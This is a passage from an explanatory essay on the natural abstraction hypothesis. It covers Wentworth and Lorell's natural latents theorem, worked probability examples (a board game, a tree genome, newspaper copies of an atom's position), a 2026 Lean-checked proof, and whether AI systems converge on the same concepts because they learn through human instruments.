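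The proviso excludes the board game, because colouring 36 squares doesn't require general intelligence. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test. Without an independent measure of generality, a defender can dismiss any disagreement between two systems by saying that one of them wasn't general enough, so only agreement would count as evidence.

Wentworth makes a more definite prediction about weaker systems. He thinks that any environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, and he expects limited agents to use different subsets of it rather than a continuum of slightly different concepts. An agent can always reason without abstractions, for example by simulating every particle, but this takes an enormous amount of computation. It can also use an abstraction that doesn't fit the world and get wrong answers. He says that reasoning that is both efficient and correct uses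 natural abstractions.

A commenter illustrates the prediction with units of length. If human history ran again, people would probably invent some unit other than the metre, as other cultures did with cubits and stadia. But they would still have a concept of distance and would still think that trees are taller than grass.

On AXRP, Wentworth concedes that a system can perform well without using natural abstractions. It could encrypt its inputs and decrypt its outputs, and still behave perfectly even though everything in between looked like noise. He expects the need for robustness to add pressure towards natural abstractions, because strategies that survive small changes in the data should tend to use them.

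Wentworth's main evidence that some such pressure exists is that babies learn a word like "apple" from one or two examples. There are 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible million-bit pictures, and any set of them could in principle be the meaning of "apple". Someone with no prior idea of what counts as a concept would need about 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ labelled pictures to find the right set, so babies must start with strong expectations. This is good evidence that humans share abstractions, but humans also share eyes, brains and needs, so it doesn't help decide between Wentworth's explanation and the essay's.

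### Learning an abstraction when it becomes useful

In their conversation, Soto raised the possibility that an AI might develop a goal about "molecular squiggles". Its concepts might then change to fit that goal, and people might no longer understand them. Wentworth answered by describing a game whose players learn how to win only late in play. Until then, they should gather resources, information and general-purpose tools, which will probably help whatever the goal turns out to be. He argued that goals of this kind reward general intelligence, which includes the ability to pick up almost any natural abstraction as needed. He thinks humans have that ability, so a person could understand the squiggles after paying attention to them.

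Soto restated the idea with two examples. He can't see infrared, but he can build a thermal camera and come to think about heat almost as easily as if he saw it. And if he learned that the position of one electron determines whether a person lives, he would care about that electron even though he could never observe it directly. As agents keep extending their reach like this, they gradually lose the peculiarities of their original senses and goals, and should end up with similar concepts. Wentworth agreed with this version. Soto called the expectation reasonable but wanted a quantitative argument for it.

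The electron example works like the atom in the rock, except that a person's life, rather than a water level, depends on the particle. It shows how different agents could come to need the same detail, because anyone who wants that person to live, or wants to predict whether they will, has a reason to track the electron. Someone who has never heard of the person has no such reason.

A commenter on the conversation objected that Wentworth had conflated two claims. People may be able to develop any natural abstraction that their own goals call for, but it doesn't follow that they can understand one that somebody else has developed. They may first have to learn many layers of simpler concepts, without knowing the goal that made those concepts worth developing. The gas is a misleading example because it has a single natural summary and no intermediate levels. Most of the world has a huge number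 of natural abstractions at many levels, and a limited agent learns the few that serve its purposes. Even agents capable of having the same intermediate goals won't learn the same abstractions unless they actually have those goals.

How much this matters depends on how many abstractions nearly everyone needs. Suppose that the world offers 10,000 and each agent learns 100. If two agents choose independently at random, they will share on average

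100 × 100/10,000 = 1.

Now suppose that 100 of the 10,000 are useful for almost any goal, and that each agent learns 80 of those and 20 of the rest. The expected overlap is

80 × 80/100 + 20 × 20/9,900 ≈ 64.

In both cases, every agent uses a subset of one discrete list, as Wentworth predicts. In the first case, the agents could hardly talk to each other. Wentworth expects the second case, since he thinks a general agent will already track the most broadly relevant abstractions. The commenter's objection still applies to the other 20 concepts, which will nearly always include ones like the position of one atom.

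A honeybee's dance tells other bees where to find food. People can learn what it means from a short description, which Wentworth's supporters count in his favour. *Abstractions are not Natural* replies that scientists took years to work the dance out, and did so only because they wanted to understand bees. Both points are fair, and together they support the claim that capable agents *can* share an abstraction if they try, which is weaker than the claim that they will.

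### Counting agents and devices as part of the world

Another defence is to accept that agents make some details matter, but treat the agents as part of nature. A commenter on the essay applied this to the board game. If nature is only the board, none of the four regions is a natural abstraction. If nature also includes the player, "top half" is natural when A plays and "rim" is natural when B plays. If both play on the same board, all four regions are natural for both, because each player has to predict the other.

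A and B want the same colour on 18 squares (the 8 middle squares in the top half and the 10 rim squares in the bottom half) and opposite colours on the other 18. If A never learned what B wanted, A would see half the board keep changing for no apparent reason.

For the rock, this is the reply from the first section, which drops the agent-free claim and keeps the given-agents claim. The commenter also saw that if anything any creature responds to is natural for whoever studies that creature, the word "natural" no longer excludes much. The reply needs a stricter test that accepts some amplified details and rejects others.

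*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) provides one. A latent variable is a variable that an observer doesn't see directly but uses to explain what it does see. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, and let Λ (lambda) be a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

1. **Mediation:** once Λ is known, the two parts say nothing further about each other, so P(X₁,X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
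2. **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

In practice both conditions hold only approximately, with errors measurable in bits. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, learning about the molecules in one chunk tells you almost nothing more about those in another.

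The central theorem is that if one variable mediates between X₁ and X₂ and another is redundant across them, the first determines the second. In the exact case, Λ mediates if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and Λ′ is redundant if it can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The values of Λ′ worked out from X₁ and from X₂ always agree, but given Λ they are also independent. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Λ′ has just one possible value once Λ is known.

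Suppose two observers explain the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, with different latent variables. If the first observer's variable is a natural latent, the second observer's variables contain the information needed to work it out, provided they account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Only natural latents have this guarantee. The second observer might use X₁ itself or X₂ itself as the explanation, so a variable that is always recoverable must be recoverable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

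The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Both observers must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and must divide the world into the same two parts. Wentworth has said that he lacks a general proof for observers whose predictions only nearly agree, though he can partly work around this. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. Finding it might be infeasible if one observer's variables are scrambled like the output of a one-way function.

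Not every system has a natural latent, as Wentworth and Lorell point out. The coin and the short-sighted caller from the first section have no exact one. The call carries 0.531 bits about the coin, but no fact can be determined with certainty both from the coin alone and from the call alone.

### The genome of a tree

Wentworth's example of a natural latent made of microscopic details is the consensus genome of a tree species, the most common letter at each position of the DNA. Most trees of the species are roughly independent of one another given that sequence and some general background, and any moderate sample of them is enough to estimate the sequence.

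To see how well a sample does, suppose that the genome has a billion letters and that each tree differs from the consensus at one letter in a hundred, independently of the others. A single tree then gives the wrong letter at about 10 million positions. With 11 trees and a majority vote, a position comes out wrong only if at least six trees differ there, which has a probability of about

462 × 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁵ = 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

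Across a billion positions, that is an average of about 0.4 wrong letters, so two separate groups of 11 trees would give almost exactly the same sequence. Real trees fit this calculation less well because close relatives share unusual letters. One sister tree's sequence gives information about another's that the consensus leaves out, so the sample should come from different places.

Biologists could tell that something like a genome existed long before anyone could read one, because something had to make the trees so alike and able to interbreed. Wentworth uses this example to distinguish knowing that a natural latent exists from knowing its value. Two agents might agree that the trees share a set of instructions even if only one of them had sequenced the genome. They would agree less than if they had the same summary, but more than Bob and Alice do about argon, because Bob has no reason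 to suspect there is anything to know.

Another commenter extended the example to the whitebark pine, which grows as an upright tree at lower elevations and as a sprawling shrub high in the mountains, where other species can also grow as shrubs. Sorting plants only by shape would separate the pine's two forms and group its shrubs with those other species, but someone who looked at more features would need the concept of the species to explain what the two forms have in common.

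As an earlier section noted, reproduction preserves these microscopic details without anybody measuring them. The copies also make them redundant.

### A published measurement and a private whim

People can make many copies of a record of an atom's position, just as cells copy a letter of DNA. Suppose the person beside the rock publishes the atom's position and newspapers in two cities print it. Each copy has a one-in-ten chance of a misprint that swaps "left" and "right". As with the repeater's 11 wires, the majority of 11 copies is wrong only about three times in ten thousand, which leaves at most 0.004 bits of uncertainty about the true position.

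Treat 11 copies from one city as X₁ and 11 from the other as X₂. Given the true position, the misprints are independent, so mediation holds exactly. The approximate version of the theorem adds the mediation error to twice the redundancy error, which gives

0 + 2 × 0.004 = 0.008 bits.

So any explanation of why the papers in the two cities agree must determine the atom's position to within 0.008 bits. That makes the reply by inclusion much stronger. The atom is now on everybody's list, whatever the person's original motive, because anyone who wants to understand the newspapers needs a variable for what they report. An outsider who studied only the newspapers would learn that they share a word with two possible values, but would have to trace the word back to the rock to learn that it refers to an atom.

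Now suppose the person looks at the atom once, opens or shuts the gate accordingly and tells nobody. The atom's position still meets the literal definition of a natural latent, with the rock as X₁ and the river as X₂. Someone who knows the rule can infer the position from either one, and the two share no other information beyond the ordinary summary. But if we add any third thing, such as a pond in the next valley, the redundancy condition fails by a full bit, because the pond contains no information about the atom's position. The newspaper example would still meet the condition if we added more cities.

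The whim also violates the theorem's other requirement. The person knows that the gate will follow the atom, while a stranger has no reason to connect them. They therefore make different predictions about the rock and the river, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they can translate each other's concepts.

If the person did it every day, a patient stranger who could somehow record every atom might discover the rule. About half of all the atoms would match the gate by chance on the first day, a quarter on the first two days, and so on. With 3 × 10²⁵ atoms to rule out, the stranger would need about

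log₂(3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 85

days before only about one atom was still matching by chance, and a few more to be confident of the right one. A single opening of the gate provides one day. The stranger would do better to inspect the microscope or question the person. An outsider could therefore work out the list in principle, as the given-agents claim requires, but would have to examine the agent to do it. Two capable strangers who saw only the rock and the river wouldn't converge on this atom.

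### The missing proof, and its replacement in 2026

Wentworth and Lorell use a strict form of redundancy, in which each part determines the latent, and call such latents deterministic. Their earlier work used "stochastic" latents, which require only that once one part is known, the other adds almost nothing about the latent. Suppose an observer's variable combines the word in the newspapers with a private coin toss. It meets the stochastic condition, because the second city's papers add nothing to the first's, but not the deterministic one, because the coin toss can't be determined from any newspaper.

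The forum version of *Natural Latents* explains that stochastic latents gave weaker guarantees about translation, with an awkward caveat on every result. A proof that a deterministic latent exists wherever a stochastic one does, with errors not much larger, would therefore help. Wentworth and Lorell announced one in 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They hoped it would connect the theory to data, since researchers can look for stochastic latents fairly easily by searching for three variables each of which mediates between the other two.

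*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found that the proof was wrong after about 20 hours of working through it, then failed to prove the result themselves. They still believed it. In tens of hours of computer searches on small examples, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one, except in a few cases that they attributed to their search getting stuck.

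In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof. He had spent about a month getting AI models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof shows that the total deterministic error is at most a constant C times the total stochastic error, for any two parts that each have finitely many states. Another researcher had written out the conjecture independently and confirmed that the proof also established that version. The first value of C was 1,771. Contributors soon reported 698 and then 96, and one reported that C can't be below 1.948.

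The size of C determines whether the result is useful in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits and C is 1,771, the result guarantees only that a deterministic latent exists with an error of at most about 1.8 bits, which is worthless for a yes-or-no fact like the atom's position. A constant of 96 lowers that bound to about 0.1 bits, and a constant of 2 would lower it to 0.002.

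The theorem about translating between observers doesn't depend on this result, so the flaw didn't affect it and the new proof doesn't extend it. Neither proof shows that natural latents are common in the world or that agents will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, which should suit systems with little room to store or send information. It is also the largest variable that is redundant, which should suit systems that can't rely on any single observation. They say this question wasn't their main focus.

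### Averaging over observers

Soto suggested a different way to make abstractions independent of any one observer. A summary would count as natural if it worked well on average across all observers and goals, or across some large class of them. One person's interest in one atom would then barely affect the average, while pressure would score well for nearly everyone who deals with gases.

Soto himself doubted that this would achieve much. Somebody has to decide how to take the average, and if observers have very different abstractions, the result won't be much use to any of them.

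The board game shows both problems. We can score each pair of regions by how many bits it gives about the colour a player wants. "Top or bottom" gives A 1 bit and B nothing, while "rim or middle" gives B 0.991 bits and A nothing. In a population with equal numbers of each, the average scores are 0.5 and 0.496, so "top or bottom" wins narrowly. If only 40% of the players are like A, the scores are 0.4 and 0.595, and "rim or middle" wins. The ranking depends on which kind of player is more common, and in both populations the winning summary is useless to at least 40% of the players.

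Averaging also hides the effect of an agent who acts, as in the 1,000-bit model when the agent announces which bit it read. Averaging is therefore a sensible way to decide what to learn before anyone knows who will act, but it poorly describes what matters once someone has acted.

Alex Altair, a researcher whose conversations partly inspired *Abstractions are not Natural*, suggested a measure that wouldn't need a population of observers. Perhaps a small change in an agent's goals changes its abstractions only slightly, and a big change in its abstractions would require exponentially different goals. The essay calls this idea promising but reports no known attempt to test it. The example of players A and B shows that the result would depend heavily on how we measure differences in goals, because short descriptions of the two players' goals look much alike.

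### AI systems that learn from human instruments

The best evidence for convergence comes from people and AI systems. Wentworth and Lorell note that human language works at all, that researchers find many concepts inside neural networks that people can recognise, and that separately trained networks often have internals similar enough for engineers to merge them. They conclude that convergence seems to be the default, at least to a large extent.

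An essay critical of this reading argues that the systems agree because they learn from data filtered in the same way. Current AI systems train mostly on photographs, text and code that people made, at the scale at which people live. More varied data wouldn't remove the filter, because people also choose what to measure and how. Engineers design satellites around human theories and point them at regions that people find interesting. Medical scans follow the categories of human medicine, and the usual ways of finding a protein's structure limit what anyone can observe about it.

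The essay also argues that the evidence that networks converge on the same concepts is strongest where convergence is least surprising. Many image-recognition networks develop detectors for edges and curves, which are close to the mathematically best way to encode small patches of an image. There is much less evidence that networks converge on concepts such as "dog" or "tree" for reasons other than similar training pictures. The essay also describes physics as a patchwork of theories for different scales that don't join up smoothly, so data from more scales might produce several sets of concepts instead of one.

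Human instruments are amplifiers in the sense of the earlier sections. Every photograph and medical scan in a training set came through a channel built to pick out some details and discard the rest. Two AI systems that learn from the same channels satisfy the theorem's assumption of shared predictions largely because people arranged it. Their agreement is real, and useful to anyone who wants to understand such systems, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent with different instruments would learn. The essay doesn't deny that strong convergence may hold across a wide range of subjects at the human scale. To find out whether the systems agree because they share instruments or would agree anyway, someone would have to compare capable systems that had learned about the same things through very different instruments.

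### Five cases

The table applies the three claims from the first section to five kinds of detail. The last column is the least certain because it depends on what agents do as well as on what is mathematically possible.

| Case | Agent-free claim: same list whatever agents exist | Given-agents claim: an outsider could work it out | Convergence claim: capable agents arrive at it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
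| Pressure, volume and temperature of a gas left alone | Holds | Holds | Probably holds for agents that deal with gases and lack far finer instruments |
| Bits in a logic circuit | Fails, because somebody had to build the circuit, though it then runs unattended | Holds | Likely for agents that use the circuit or have to predict it |
| Consensus genome of a tree species | Holds, since cells copy it without anyone measuring it | Holds | Likely for agents that study many trees closely, though they may know that it exists long before they can read it |
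| Published measurement of one atom | Fails | Holds, and the copies make it easy | Likely for agents that follow the publications, unlikely for others |
| One atom that controls a gate once, on a private whim | Fails | Holds in principle, but only by examining the agent | Fails |
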